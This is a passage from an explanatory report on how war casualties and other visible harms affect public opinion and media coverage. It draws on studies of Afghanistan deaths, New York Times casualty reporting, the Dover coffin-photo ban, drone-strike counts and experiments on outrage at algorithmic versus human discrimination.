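| Ally's soldier, enemy action | +0.2 (0.1) | +0.034 (0.017) |

An ally's death affected opinion about a quarter as much as a compatriot's and coverage about a third as much, though both estimates were only marginally significant. Fetzer and colleagues also checked whether deaths in the week after the interview, which nobody could have known about yet, had an effect, and found none.

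They explain the result for accidents by arguing that a combat death is a sign that the war is going badly, whereas a vehicle crash is little indication of who is winning. This agrees with Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler. But the estimate for accidents is very imprecise, with a standard error that allows for anything from a fall of about 2.2 points to a rise of about 1 point, which includes the 0.8 points for combat deaths. The data therefore do not establish that the public ignores accidents. If the public does react less to accidents, an organisation whose software has harmed someone has good reason to call the harm a glitch.

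At 0.8 points per death, a week with five deaths would shift opinion by 4 points, but the effect fades. In the working paper by Fetzer and colleagues, a death in the past day added 1.6 points, and one two to seven days earlier added 0.6. The study was not designed to show whether these short-lived effects add up to a lasting change.

The effect also changed over the years. Before 2010, each death added 1.1 points. In 2010 and 2011, after President Obama had sent more troops, the estimate was 1.8 points lower, so the original effect had disappeared. Fetzer and colleagues suggest that people had become used to the losses. Mueller's curve also predicts that later deaths matter less, but that they still matter. The final version also reports that younger, poorer and less educated people reacted more strongly, while men and women reacted alike.

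### Sports finals and the news

Combat deaths increased both newspaper coverage and support for withdrawal, but that does not prove the coverage changed people's minds. Politicians may have spoken out after a death, or people may have heard about it from friends. To isolate the effect of the coverage, Fetzer and colleagues looked for times when a death was likely to get less of it for reasons unrelated to the war. They relied on news pressure, which occurs when other events crowd a story out of the news.

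The researchers listed the dates of major finals in each country's leading team sport: basketball in the United States, ice hockey in Canada and football in Europe. For American basketball they included the conference finals, which decide who plays for the national title. They identified everyone who had answered the survey on the day of a final or the day after, and added a term to the equation that allowed recent combat deaths to have a different effect on these people. The fighting in Afghanistan did not follow the sporting calendar, and the finals were between clubs rather than national teams, so they were unlikely to stir up patriotism. If deaths had less effect around a final, the most likely reason was that fewer people had noticed them.

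| Effect of one more combat death | Other days | Around a final |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles, in standard deviations | +0.114 | +0.068 |
| Support for withdrawal, in percentage points | +0.7 | −0.3 |

The effect on coverage shrank by about 40%. The effect on opinion, −0.3 in the table, was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Finals also brought more articles about sport, as the theory requires.

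Opinion stopped responding altogether during the finals, which is odd because newspapers still gave the deaths more than half the usual extra coverage. Fans may have watched the match and skipped the news, in which case the finals reduced attention to the coverage as well as the amount of coverage. Television may also have cut its coverage more than newspapers did. Or the opinion estimate may be inaccurate, since the difference between finals and other days is significant only at the 10% level.

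The evidence is also narrower than the nine-country sample suggests. Finals coincided with recent combat deaths on only 13 days, 11 in the United States and two in Britain. Of the 810 people who answered the survey on those days, 771 were American, so the result is largely about the basketball season in one country. Every American who answered around a final did so within a week of a combat death, so the American data compare finals that followed more deaths with finals that followed fewer, and include no final that followed a week without any.

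Fetzer and colleagues tested whether chance could have produced the pattern by assigning the finals to random dates 500 times. The real result was more extreme than most of the random ones, which supports the finding, although the test cannot make up for having so few days. The study is still some of the best available evidence that a death on the public record must also get attention to have an effect, because the military announced the deaths in finals week just as it announced the others.

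### Telling people the toll

The same researchers ran an experiment in 2020 with 1,029 American adults. Everyone read that the war in Afghanistan was the longest in modern American history. One group also learned how many American troops had died in action, and another learned the figure for NATO allies. Participants then chose on a four-point scale whether to send more troops, keep the same number, reduce it or withdraw completely.

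Seeing the American toll moved the average answer 0.13 steps towards withdrawal on a four-point scale, or 0.20 steps after Fetzer and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. Only the adjusted figure is significant at the usual 5% level. Seeing the allied toll had a smaller effect, which was not significant, but the difference between the two effects was not significant either (p = 0.13). The article describes people who saw the American toll as "up to 20% more likely" to support withdrawal, which is misleading because the result is a fifth of one step on the scale.

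Random assignment should make the groups similar from the start, so a result that grows by half after adjustment is not very secure. The result also fits poorly with Berinsky's 2005 survey, in which similar information had little effect. But the two wars were at different stages, and by 2020 leaders of both American parties had called for an end to the war in Afghanistan.

### The war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has been unpopular despite far fewer American deaths than in Iraq or Vietnam. By 1 May the Pentagon had announced 13 deaths. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), about as many Americans already called the war a mistake as had said so of Iraq in 2006, after 2,402 deaths, and of Vietnam in 1971, after more than 50,000.

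Mueller's curve cannot explain this through deaths alone. If the number of wounded rises in proportion to deaths, his slope implies that support should be more than 50 points lower after 50,000 deaths than after 13. The wars differ mainly in their initial support. About 70% of Americans backed the Iraq war in its early months and about 90% backed the war in Afghanistan, whereas approval of the Iran war has been below 40% from the start, according to Defense News' *Just one in three Americans backs Iran war*. *War with No Rally* (2026), a review of the polling, reports early support close to 50% in some polls but finds that it declined after the first week.

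The reasons people gave had little to do with the number of dead. Majorities said that diplomacy had not run its course, that the fighting was going badly, and that Washington had done little planning for the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Some critics argued that the United States was losing, according to Brookings' *Most Americans say the Iran war is bad for America* (2026). Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler would expect a war to be unpopular when most people think it is going badly. Berinsky would point to the difference between the parties. In July, 61% of Republicans thought the war had been worthwhile, compared with 10% of Democrats.

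People have been poor at predicting how they will react to war casualties. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed before the military announced the first American deaths, 42% of Republicans said they would be less likely to support the campaign against Iran if it led to troops being killed or injured (New India Abroad's *Just one in four Americans say they back US strikes on Iran*). About a week later, after seven deaths in action, a Washington Post poll found less opposition than at the start of the war, as SSRS's *What do Americans think about the U.S. war with Iran* (2026) reports. Yet most respondents called the number of casualties unacceptable, so evidently a person can object to the losses without turning against the war.

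A later change looks more like a response to losses. The attack that killed Staff Sgt. Rampersad on 17 July came during a nearly two-week escalation in which other American troops also died. In a poll shortly afterwards, 61% of Republicans approved of President Trump's handling of Iran, down from 71% in June, according to AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026). Overall approval stayed at roughly three in ten. Disapproval among Democrats had little room to rise, since it was already at 96%. But two polls a month apart cannot separate the effect of the deaths from that of the renewed fighting, and nobody has yet published a study of this war that compares interviews just before and just after a death.

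### From opinion to decisions

The evidence that public opinion changed government decisions is weaker than the evidence that deaths changed public opinion. The Dutch governing coalition collapsed in early 2010 over whether to stay in Afghanistan. The CIA worried that casualties might push France and Germany to leave as well. François Hollande later promised withdrawal in his campaign for the French presidency, and almost all French troops left Afghanistan shortly after he won.

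Fetzer and colleagues describe such cases as suggestive rather than conclusive. Their survey data cannot settle the matter, because the Netherlands was not among the nine countries, and only two French soldiers died in combat during the French interviews. Political parties were also involved in both decisions and may have had their own reasons to want the troops home. The rest of the coalition largely held together until NATO began handing over security to Afghan forces in 2011. In Denmark, public support persisted as casualties rose, and some researchers think that agreement among political leaders makes the public less sensitive to losses.

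Elections do not give leaders clear instructions either. Musgrave points out that George H. W. Bush lost in 1992 after a quick and popular war against Iraq, while his son won in 2004 during a long and unpopular one. The Republicans then lost control of Congress in 2006, and the deaths of local service members in Iraq contributed to their losses. George W. Bush responded by sending more troops, so for at least the next year policy moved in the opposite direction from the one most voters wanted.

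Musgrave notes, following Berinsky and Druckman, that research by Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler led the George W. Bush administration to change how it talked about the Iraq war. If the public tolerates deaths when it expects victory, a president can try to raise expectations instead of reducing deaths. Pressure from visible harm may therefore lead officials to improve their public relations before they improve the policy.

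Governments may also act before any harm occurs. On the eve of NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo, President Clinton said on television that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight. Pilots flew at 15,000 feet, beyond the range of anti-aircraft fire. Bahador and Walker attribute these choices to fear of how the public would react to American deaths, and note that the announcement revealed to the enemy which attacks it did not need to prepare for. No survey of reactions to casualties could detect this kind of public influence, because the casualties never happened. It may be the most important kind, but it is hard to prove, since commanders also have military and moral reasons to keep pilots alive.

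In July 2026 a White House spokeswoman said that President Trump would not base his Iran decisions on "fluid opinion polls" (Defense News). But his administration has tried to revise the count of Americans killed in the war, which stood at 18 late that month, according to PBS News' *How views on Trump's handling of Iran have shifted*.

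## What the news reported about war deaths and who controlled it

Studies of war and public opinion usually compare polls with official death counts, but most voters never look at those counts. They learn about a war from the news, which reports only part of what happens. In *Assumed Transmission in Political Science*, Althaus, Swigger and colleagues (2011) criticised other political scientists for assuming that news of casualties reached the public. They examined a century of newspaper coverage to see whether it had.

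### American deaths in The New York Times

The researchers randomly chose 125 days, about one in sixty, from the periods when American forces were fighting in the two world wars, the Korean and Vietnam wars and the Iraq war. For Iraq they stopped in late 2006, while the war was still going on. Coders read every war story the New York Times published on those days, 1,977 in all, including editorials. They counted a story as mentioning American deaths even if the only mention was a passing phrase such as "our losses".

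By this generous test, 11% of war stories on an average day mentioned American deaths, and on a fifth of the days none did. A second article from the same project, *Uplifting Manhood to Wonderful Heights?* (Althaus, Swigger and colleagues, 2014), also gives the average number of Americans who died each day. The table combines the two sets of figures.

| War | American deaths per day | War stories per day | Stories per day mentioning American deaths | Share of war stories |
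|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 198 | 16.0 | 1.6 | 10% |
| Second World War | 297 | 36.9 | 2.2 | 6% |
| Korea | 33 | 11.9 | 1.1 | 9% |
| Vietnam | 18 | 10.4 | 1.3 | 13% |
| Iraq (to late 2006) | 2 | 12.7 | 2.5 | 20% |

About 150 times as many Americans died each day in the Second World War as in Iraq, yet the newspaper ran roughly the same number of stories mentioning American deaths. Althaus and colleagues attribute this to limited space. Editors give a continuing war a fairly steady amount of room, and deaths get a small, equally steady share of it. Reporters also tend to write about whatever officials are discussing, and few leaders gain from discussing their own side's losses during a war.

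Readers would have found it especially hard to follow the running total of deaths, the figure used in Mueller's curve. Only 41 of the 1,977 stories gave the number of Americans who had died since the war began, and 16 compared losses in one period with losses in another, the comparison behind Gartner and Segura's measure of recent casualties. Totals appeared more often during the Iraq war, but mainly because the Times had started printing them with its "Names of the Dead" lists, which appeared on page 12 on average.

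Althaus and colleagues then tested what made a story more likely to mention American deaths. The number of deaths in the previous 30 days had no significant effect, and it made no difference whether losses were rising or falling. Mentions were more common on days with more combat stories, at least for the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Half of all stories that mentioned deaths also described combat.

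The other strong influence was how well the war seemed to be going. Coders scored each story's outlook from −1 (defeat likely) to +1 (victory likely), and the researchers averaged the scores for each day. Their model predicts that the share of stories mentioning American deaths will be 14 percentage points lower on a very optimistic day than on a neutral day, and 11 points higher on a very pessimistic day. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, since a fall of 14 points from the average of 11% would make the share negative.

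This finding complicates the dispute over whether support for a war falls because of casualties or because people expect the war to fail. If newspapers mention deaths mainly when a war is going badly, their readers learn about both at once. Polls alone can't show whether someone who turns against the war after a bad month is reacting to the deaths, to the prospect of losing, or to the change in coverage.

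### How the paper described the dead

According to the 2014 article, 35% of the stories that mentioned American deaths named at least one of the dead. Nearly half of those were bare lists, such as a page 16 item from October 1968 with the names, ranks and home towns of seven servicemen from the New York area. Without the lists, the proportion ranges from 7% in the Korean War to 29% in the First World War, with no clear trend over the century.

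Stories that gave more than a name were often about local men. In April 2003 the Times described a memorial of dyed carnations and empty champagne bottles outside the Manhattan building where Staff Sgt. Riayan Tejeda, a marine who had died in Iraq, grew up. Official notices provide names, but reporters have to visit the neighbourhood to find details like these. Althaus and colleagues cite psychological research in which people felt more sympathy for a single named victim than for a group of named victims.

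The paper also sometimes reported enemy losses alongside American ones. Its 1945 headline on the capture of Okinawa put American casualties at 45,029 and the "foe's" at 94,401. In an experiment the article cites, people thought a battle had gone better when they read about both sides' losses than when they read only about American losses. From the First World War to Korea, 18% of stories mentioning American deaths also mentioned enemy deaths. The figure was 44% for Vietnam and 9% for Iraq.

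The Times presented American losses in Vietnam in a more flattering context than losses in the other four wars, but Mueller found that support for the war fell as casualties mounted, much as it had during the Korean War. Either this kind of framing has less effect outside the laboratory or something else outweighed it.

In Iraq, more than seven Americans were wounded for each one who died, but the newspaper concentrated on the dead. It ran 211 stories that mentioned American deaths, only 23 of them on the front page. Most of the 211 stories took no position on whether the war was right. Before Vietnam, those that did were more likely to praise the American cause than to criticise it.

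Althaus and colleagues conclude that news does not routinely give Americans detailed and accurate casualty information, and they call the case "closed." Their evidence is strong for the New York Times, but few Americans read it, and the researchers had no opinion data to show how readers reacted. Local newspapers and television may influence opinion more. The 2014 article cites research that found local casualty news had a larger short-term effect on support for a war than national news did. This would help explain why Gartner and Segura found that deaths from a person's own area matter.

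### Why deaths in Afghanistan still raised coverage

Fetzer and colleagues found that combat deaths in Afghanistan raised newspaper coverage. They counted all articles that mentioned the country or its capital, whereas Althaus and colleagues measured the share of one newspaper's war stories that mentioned deaths, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the results above.

Suppose a newspaper normally runs ten stories about a war, one of which mentions deaths. After a bad week it runs twenty, and two of them mention deaths. The number of stories mentioning deaths has doubled, but their share of the war coverage is still one in ten.

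One check by Fetzer and colleagues fits this explanation. After combat deaths, newspapers published more articles with negative language, but each article contained no more negative words than usual. They also published more articles about death and injury, so the difference between counting all articles and counting mentions of deaths can't explain everything. The difference between measuring a number and measuring a share matters more.

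Timing probably matters too. Fetzer and colleagues looked at deaths in the previous week, while Althaus and colleagues added up deaths over 30 days and sampled only one day in sixty. The second design could easily miss a burst of coverage lasting a few days. Americans also died nearly every day in Vietnam and the world wars, so one more death was not very newsworthy, whereas Canadian or Italian deaths in Afghanistan were rare. To settle the question, researchers would need to apply both measures to the same newspapers on the same days.

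If both findings are right, deaths bring a war back into the news, but readers learn little from the coverage about how many people have died. That would fit Berinsky's finding that many Americans did not know the death toll in Iraq.

### The ban on photographing coffins

During the Vietnam War, pictures of coffins coming home appeared regularly on American television and in print. In 1983, after the bombing of the US embassy in Beirut, President Reagan posed for photographers in front of a row of coffins, and the White House gave the pictures to the press.

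The trouble over media coverage of returning war dead began with the invasion of Panama, according to a chronology in the National Security Archive's *Obama Administration Lifts Blanket Ban on Media Coverage of the Return* (2009). On 21 December 1989, the first American dead arrived at Dover Air Force Base in Delaware while President George H. W. Bush was giving a news conference. Three networks showed both events on a split screen, so Bush appeared to be joking beside the coffins. Viewers called the White House to complain.

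In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Pentagon barred the media from covering the arrival of remains. The Los Angeles Times' *Gulf War Dead to Receive Full Military Burials* (1991) reported that it also held no honour services at Dover, reasoning that home towns were the best place to honour the dead. Officials made many exceptions to the media ban. In 1996 they let photographers in for a cabinet secretary who had died in a plane crash, and in 2000 the Pentagon itself distributed pictures of the coffins from the bombed destroyer USS Cole. In March 2003, the month the United States invaded Iraq, the Pentagon issued a broader ban. A year later, a senior official who had to explain the exceptions said he knew of no general standard for them.

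The military was still taking its own photographs, which were government records. Russ Kick, who ran a website called The Memory Hole, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal documents. The Air Force refused, then released 361 images on appeal in April 2004. Ralph Begleiter, a former CNN correspondent, sued for more with the National Security Archive, a group that collects and publishes government documents. By July 2005 the total number of images released had reached 721, and one had appeared on the front page of the Washington Post.

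The National Security Archive adds that the military stopped taking such photographs once it was clear it had no legal basis for withholding them. Freedom of information laws give people access only to records that exist, so an organisation can avoid disclosure by no longer making them. A request for the error rate of a benefits system would fail for the same reason if nobody had tested the system.

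Defense Secretary Robert Gates ended the blanket ban on 26 February 2009, and the media have since been able to photograph a coffin's arrival if the family agrees. *Defense officials to allow photographs of caskets with family's permission* (Kruzel, 2009) quotes Gates as saying that the decision belonged to those most directly affected. The Archive's director, a campaigner who had helped to sue the Pentagon, said that the ban had clearly been meant to hide the toll of war. Officials had explained the ban as a matter of where best to honour the dead. The dates suggest a motive but do not prove it.

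The ban also removed less information than its critics sometimes implied, because the Pentagon went on publishing the names and numbers of the dead. The public lost the pictures, which can make a death more salient. The 2014 article by Althaus and colleagues cites several studies in which images of the American dead affected support for a war more than words alone. Yet support for the Iraq war halved between 2003 and 2008, while the ban was in force and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon lifts media ban on photos of war dead*, strictly enforced. Support might have fallen faster if coffins had appeared on the evening news, but there is no comparable war without a ban to check this against.

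### Attacks timed to other news

A government that cannot control the press may still be able to choose when to take actions that the press will report. In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015) tested whether Israel did this during its conflict with the Palestinians.

They combined daily records of attacks by both sides from 2000 to 2011 with the contents of the evening news on the American networks ABC, CBS and NBC. To measure news pressure, they added up the length of each day's top three stories on other subjects. Because a big story might have had some hidden connection with the conflict, they also listed predictable events unrelated to foreign affairs, such as primaries, presidential inaugurations and major sports fixtures.

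Israeli forces attacked on 53.2% of the days just before such events and on 38.7% of other days. Zhuravskaya (2017), in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*, reports that the daily number of victims was also about one and a half times as high on the days just before these events as on other days.

Several further results point to deliberate timing:

- Attacks did not become more common around natural disasters, which also dominate the news but which nobody can plan for.
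- Only attacks with heavy weapons, such as missiles and artillery, followed the American calendar. These are more likely to kill civilians, and 68% of them caused deaths, compared with 34% of all Israeli operations.
- Targeted killings did not follow it. The army regards these as urgent and carries them out when it gets the chance.
- Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern. Armed groups may want publicity for their attacks as often as they want to avoid it.

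Durante and Zhuravskaya examined news broadcasts to explain why the attacks came the day before a big event rather than on the day itself. American television was more likely to cover an attack on the day it happened than on the next day. Same-day and next-day reports gave the number of victims about equally often, but next-day reports were much more likely to include personal stories, interviews with relatives and scenes of mourning. By then reporters had been able to reach the families and film the funerals. If an attack came the day before an election, the news would still report the number of victims, but coverage of the funerals would have to compete with the election results.

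Nobody has produced an order telling commanders to schedule attacks around American events. The researchers infer intent from a pattern over eleven years, which cannot show why the army chose the date of any particular attack. They quote Moshe Ya'alon, who was about to become Israel's chief of staff in 2002, as saying that the army scheduled helicopter operations after dark to make them hard to photograph. This shows that officers thought about cameras, but it doesn't show whether they considered American primaries. Fetzer and colleagues found a weaker response to combat deaths around sports finals, which suggests that such timing could work.

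### Drone strikes and private contractors

A drone has no crew on board, so a strike that goes wrong seldom leads to a casualty notice at home. The people harmed are in the country where the missile lands, and the American press has given them little coverage. In the New York Times sample, only ten of the 1,977 stories named a dead civilian. The newspaper mentioned civilian deaths more often when covering Iraq than when covering Korea or Vietnam, but was no more likely to name the victims.

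Outsiders had no official figures for strikes beyond recognised war zones until 1 July 2016, when the Obama administration said that 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians (UPI, 2016). That is one civilian death for every four to seven strikes. Many of the strikes were by drones, and the places hit included Pakistan, Yemen, Libya and Somalia. Dawn's *Drones killed only 64 to 116 civilians since 2009* reported that independent groups tracking the strikes had counted more civilian deaths.

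The same day, President Obama signed an executive order requiring the count every year. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law, the director of national intelligence or another official had to report the number of counter-terrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities and the number of combatants and civilians killed in them. Small Wars Journal adds that the report had to give general reasons for any differences from credible counts by non-governmental organisations. This requirement was unusual because it made the government respond to rival figures. But the first release gave a single range for seven years of strikes in several countries, so outsiders with lists of individual strikes could not tell from it which ones the government had counted differently.

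President Trump revoked the reporting clause on 6 March 2019, less than three years later. In a letter to congressional committees, the White House referred to reporting requirements that Congress had set since 2016. Some reporting continued, as Military Times' *Trump ends some types of civilian casualty reporting* (2019) noted, and the change did not affect strikes in active war zones. But the clause had covered every part of the government. Its removal ended the requirement for strikes by the CIA and other intelligence agencies, according to The Washington Times (2019). The campaign group Human Rights First objected that Congress's rules left out critical information the clause had required.

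A president could create the duty to publish an annual count with a signature, so the next president could remove it the same way. The strikes that the government stopped counting publicly each year were also among the hardest for anyone else to count, because intelligence agencies work in secret.

Using private contractors also makes losses less visible. Because the military does not announce their deaths, a government that replaces soldiers with contractors can reduce its published death toll even if as many people die. Fetzer and colleagues leave for future research whether voters would mind contractors' deaths as much as soldiers' deaths if they heard about them. They suggest that people might distinguish between those who fight from duty and those who fight for pay.

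### Software and the choice of targets

The strike on the school in Minab attracted worldwide attention although its victims were Iranian, so deaths on the other side can become highly visible. It is much harder to find out what part software played in the strike.

The United Nations found the United States responsible for the strike, and senior officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran. Neither fact establishes that Maven selected the school. Bloomberg's sources said it did, while Semafor's sources blamed people.

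The two accounts may not conflict. A program can recommend striking a building based on outdated information, and an officer can approve the strike without checking, in which case both contributed to the deaths. To find out whether this happened, an investigator would need to know what the system recommended, what data it used, who reviewed the recommendation and how long they spent on it. The Pentagon would hold any such records.

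The reporting clause that Trump revoked required the government to disclose the number of strikes on terrorist targets outside areas of active hostilities and the number of deaths, but not how the targets were chosen. A complete count of civilian deaths could show that strikes were killing more people after an army adopted new software. But the count alone would not show whether the software was the cause, because the army might also have started to strike more often or in more crowded places.

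## Experiments on how people respond to information about harm

Researchers have directly tested how readers react to learning about a harm, which newspaper archives do not record. They gave randomly chosen groups different texts about the harm and compared their answers.

### Civilian deaths in an allied country

Fetzer and colleagues studied reactions to the deaths of a country's own soldiers and found that information about the American death toll in Afghanistan moved people slightly towards withdrawal. *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement* (Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin, 2024) examines reactions to the deaths of foreign civilians in a war that Americans are not fighting.

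One study began with a panel of American adults, 2,020 at the start, who were surveyed six times between July 2022 and September 2023. In each survey, participants chose the aspect of the war in Ukraine they heard about most often in the news, and on average 21% chose civilian casualties. In the next survey, those participants approved of US support for Ukraine more than others did, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. But people who already cared about Ukraine may have looked for such news, so the panel could not show whether the news or the support came first.

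In one experiment, 1,200 people, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, read an illustrated article about the war in Ukraine. One version put the number of Ukrainian civilians killed or injured at over 100,000 and linked many of these casualties to Russian attacks on homes, schools and hospitals. The other described the situation as complicated and mentioned no casualties. The first version raised approval of US support by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, among Republicans as well as Democrats. When the experiment was repeated with 800 people chosen to resemble the American population, the increase was 0.18 points.

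These shifts are small. In the same 1,200-person experiment, a fact sheet that described Ukraine as similar to the United States produced 0.40 points more support than one that described it as different.

Another 800 people read about either 100,000 civilian or 100,000 military casualties. Support was 0.22 points higher among those who read about civilian casualties. Everyone read about casualties, so the experiment can't show whether or how Ukrainian military losses affect support.

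In the last experiment, 300 participants each saw ten pairs of invented wars, all between an American ally and an American adversary, and chose which of the two allies should get more US help. Raising civilian casualties in an allied country from zero to 100,000 increased that country's chance of being chosen by about 40 percentage points. Civilian casualties in the adversary country had no significant effect.

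People did not reject an ally because more civilians had died on the other side. Americans may still care about an enemy's civilians, but the experiment gave them little chance to show it. They had to pick one of the two allies, so someone upset by the adversary's losses could not ask the United States to stay out of both wars.

Kraitzman and colleagues think empathy explains the effect of an ally's losses. People who read about civilian casualties reported more empathy, and those who reported more empathy favoured US support more strongly. However, participants answered the empathy questions after giving their views on policy, so some may have described feelings that matched the answer they had just given. The researchers tested other orderings of cause and effect, and theirs fitted the data best, which supports their explanation but does not prove it.

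Deaths can therefore push opinion in opposite directions. Americans turn against a war when their own soldiers die in it, and Kraitzman and colleagues cite research in which foreign civilian deaths also led to calls for withdrawal if American forces were fighting. But when a hostile government kills an ally's civilians, Americans want their country to do more. In the Ukraine experiments, participants read an article that reported the harm and who was responsible in the same sentence. People who hear about harm from an automated decision system are often not told who was responsible.

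Public pressure on benefit systems could also go either way. HMRC's travel-data programme stopped payments to eligible families and also caught claimants who had emigrated. Voters may want the programme stopped if they hear only about the families, or expanded if they hear only about the emigrants.

### One named victim or many

Charities and reporters have long believed that a story about one named person moves an audience more than statistics do. The best-known evidence comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), in which participants earned five dollars for filling in a survey and could then donate some of it. According to The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*, they gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one identified victim and $1.14 after reading statistics about people in need. Those who received both gave $1.43, so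 adding the statistics seemed to cancel most of the increase in donations produced by the story.

Small and colleagues also taught participants about this inconsistency. Those participants gave less to the identified victim and no more to the others.

The usual explanation is that readers can picture one person and feel for them, while a million people are hard to imagine. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) point out in *The elusive power of the individual victim* that the two appeals in the original experiment also differed in other ways. The appeal for one victim had a photograph, told a story, concerned a child and explained how the money would help the child. The statistical appeal had bullet points, no picture or such explanation, and covered adults as well. Any of these differences could have produced the larger donations.

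In Hart and colleagues' first experiment, 924 Americans saw a professionally designed appeal from an invented charity for women in poverty. The appeal featured one named woman, five named women, statistics about millions, or statistics together with one woman. In a second experiment, with 1,085 people, the researchers varied the text and the picture separately. They found no significant difference between one victim and many in either experiment.

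Results are similar across the wider literature. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Identifying a victim therefore accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. One of the largest experiments in the set, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of 0.004.

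Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) then reanalysed those experiments to correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and of researchers to leave the rest unpublished. The correlation fell to 0.002. They also repeated the work of Small and colleagues and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the replication as failed and gives the share of variation explained as 0.000, with an upper limit of 0.003.

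Very little of the original claim that identifying a victim increases donations has held up, though the effect on feelings has held up better. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports experiments in which details about a victim repeatedly made people more emotional without making them more willing to donate. In one experiment, a personal letter from a child's parents raised emotion but lowered willingness to give, compared with a plain description of a hospital's work.

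Donations are also a poor measure of political pressure. Someone who wants a benefits agency to change its software needs other people to support a policy, and statistics may win that support better than stories do. Hart and colleagues describe research by Shanto Iyengar in which people supported welfare more after seeing information about poverty across the United States than after seeing the story of one poor person. A single story can lead an audience to hold that person responsible for being poor. But Hart and colleagues also measured support for policy and found no advantage for either approach.

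People may judge a wrongdoer less harshly when there are more victims. *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved* describes an experiment in which participants judged someone who had harmed either one client or several. Their combined rating of the harm, the breach of trust and the culprit's guilt averaged 6.34 for one victim and 5.63 for several. If this finding is right, an organisation whose system harms thousands could face milder judgement than one that harms a single customer. But only about 90 people took part, split among three groups, and the history of research on named victims is a good reason to wait for a larger study.

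These findings weaken one argument drawn from the coverage of war. Althaus and colleagues cited psychological research on sympathy for named victims when they discussed how newspapers describe the dead. Naming a victim probably changes readers' behaviour less than that research suggested. A named victim may still make a story more likely to appear, because a reporter needs somebody to interview, but none of these experiments tested that.

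### Outrage at software and at people

When a story about a biased hiring process reaches the public, people's reactions may depend on whether a person or a program rejected the applicants. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight main studies and several replications, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022).

Most of the experiments used versions of the same story, based on a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned. In the story, a technology company hires almost no women. An outside audit traces this to the first stage of hiring, where each application is rated from one to five stars and women get lower ratings than men. Half of the participants read that a personnel specialist gave the ratings, and half read that a self-learning algorithm did.

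In the main test, with 770 Americans after exclusions, average outrage was 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the person. The gap is about 0.42 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random reader of the human version would be angrier than a random reader of the algorithm version about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In a British sample of 1,503 people, selected to resemble the population, the gap was 0.26 standard deviations, equivalent to about 57%. In a study of racial discrimination with 122 people, the gap was 0.80 standard deviations, but the British figure is a safer guide because the sample was much larger.

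The results for questions about the company differ from those for questions about outrage at the discrimination. The table gives average ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Algorithm | Person | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discriminatory actions | 61.1 | 73.4 | Yes |
| Outrage at the company, before they learned of the discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 | Yes |
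| Outrage at the company, afterwards | 64.5 | 60.2 | No |
| Blame, anger and wish to punish the company | 54.4 | 59.7 | Yes |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49.1 | 66.6 | Yes |

People disliked the company's use of an algorithm before they knew of any wrongdoing. News of the discrimination then raised their outrage by 41 points, compared with 49 points for the company that used a person. Bigman and colleagues treat the smaller rise as support for their theory, and it does support the theory as a measure of the outrage added by the news. But a regulator or chief executive has to deal with people's total outrage, which was no lower for the company that used the algorithm.

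The large gap in liability should also be interpreted cautiously. The participants, all men, read that the lawsuit required proof of intentional prejudice. It is reasonable to think that this is harder to prove when software made the ratings. The gap might have been smaller if participants had been asked about discrimination without a requirement to prove intent.

Bigman and colleagues attribute the lower outrage to perceived motive. People get angry at discrimination partly because they think the culprit dislikes the victims, and they are less ready to believe that software dislikes anyone. In the main test, differences in perceived prejudice accounted statistically for the whole gap in outrage. An experiment with 783 people gave stronger evidence by varying who had written the software. When it came from a company notorious for mistreating women, outrage averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale,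 nearly the same as the 5.85 for a human culprit. When it came from a company founded and run by women, the average was 4.96, although the software did the same thing to the same applicants.

In a further experiment, some participants read that the algorithm had humanlike tastes and preferences, while others read that it was a calculating tool. The first group thought the algorithm was more prejudiced, as the theory predicts, but unexpectedly they were no more outraged. Motive may be only part of the explanation.

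Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, outrage was 6.16 out of 7 when the culprit was an algorithm and 6.60 when it was a person. The difference was largest among those who said they knew most about AI. The type of culprit made no significant difference to what the employees thought should happen next. They wanted a public apology, an internal audit and an effort to hire more women about equally in both cases. The study could have missed a modest difference with so few people, but these demands are closer to oversight than anger is.

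One of the researchers has since reported evidence against the explanation. In four studies with 1,252 people, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, found that participants considered an algorithm more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. They presented this as a conference poster and did not explain the reversal in its short abstract. Attitudes to software may have changed, or small differences in the story may have a large effect. Either way, lower outrage at algorithms is better treated as a finding about particular stories than as a fixed feature of human psychology.

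In the experiments in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a discriminatory explanation for a decision increased the blame people put on the AI system's developer and user, but not on the system itself. People may underreact to discrimination by algorithms, according to the paper. For oversight, though, blaming the developer is more useful than blaming the program, because the developer can be fined or can fix the program.

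### News about the harms of AI

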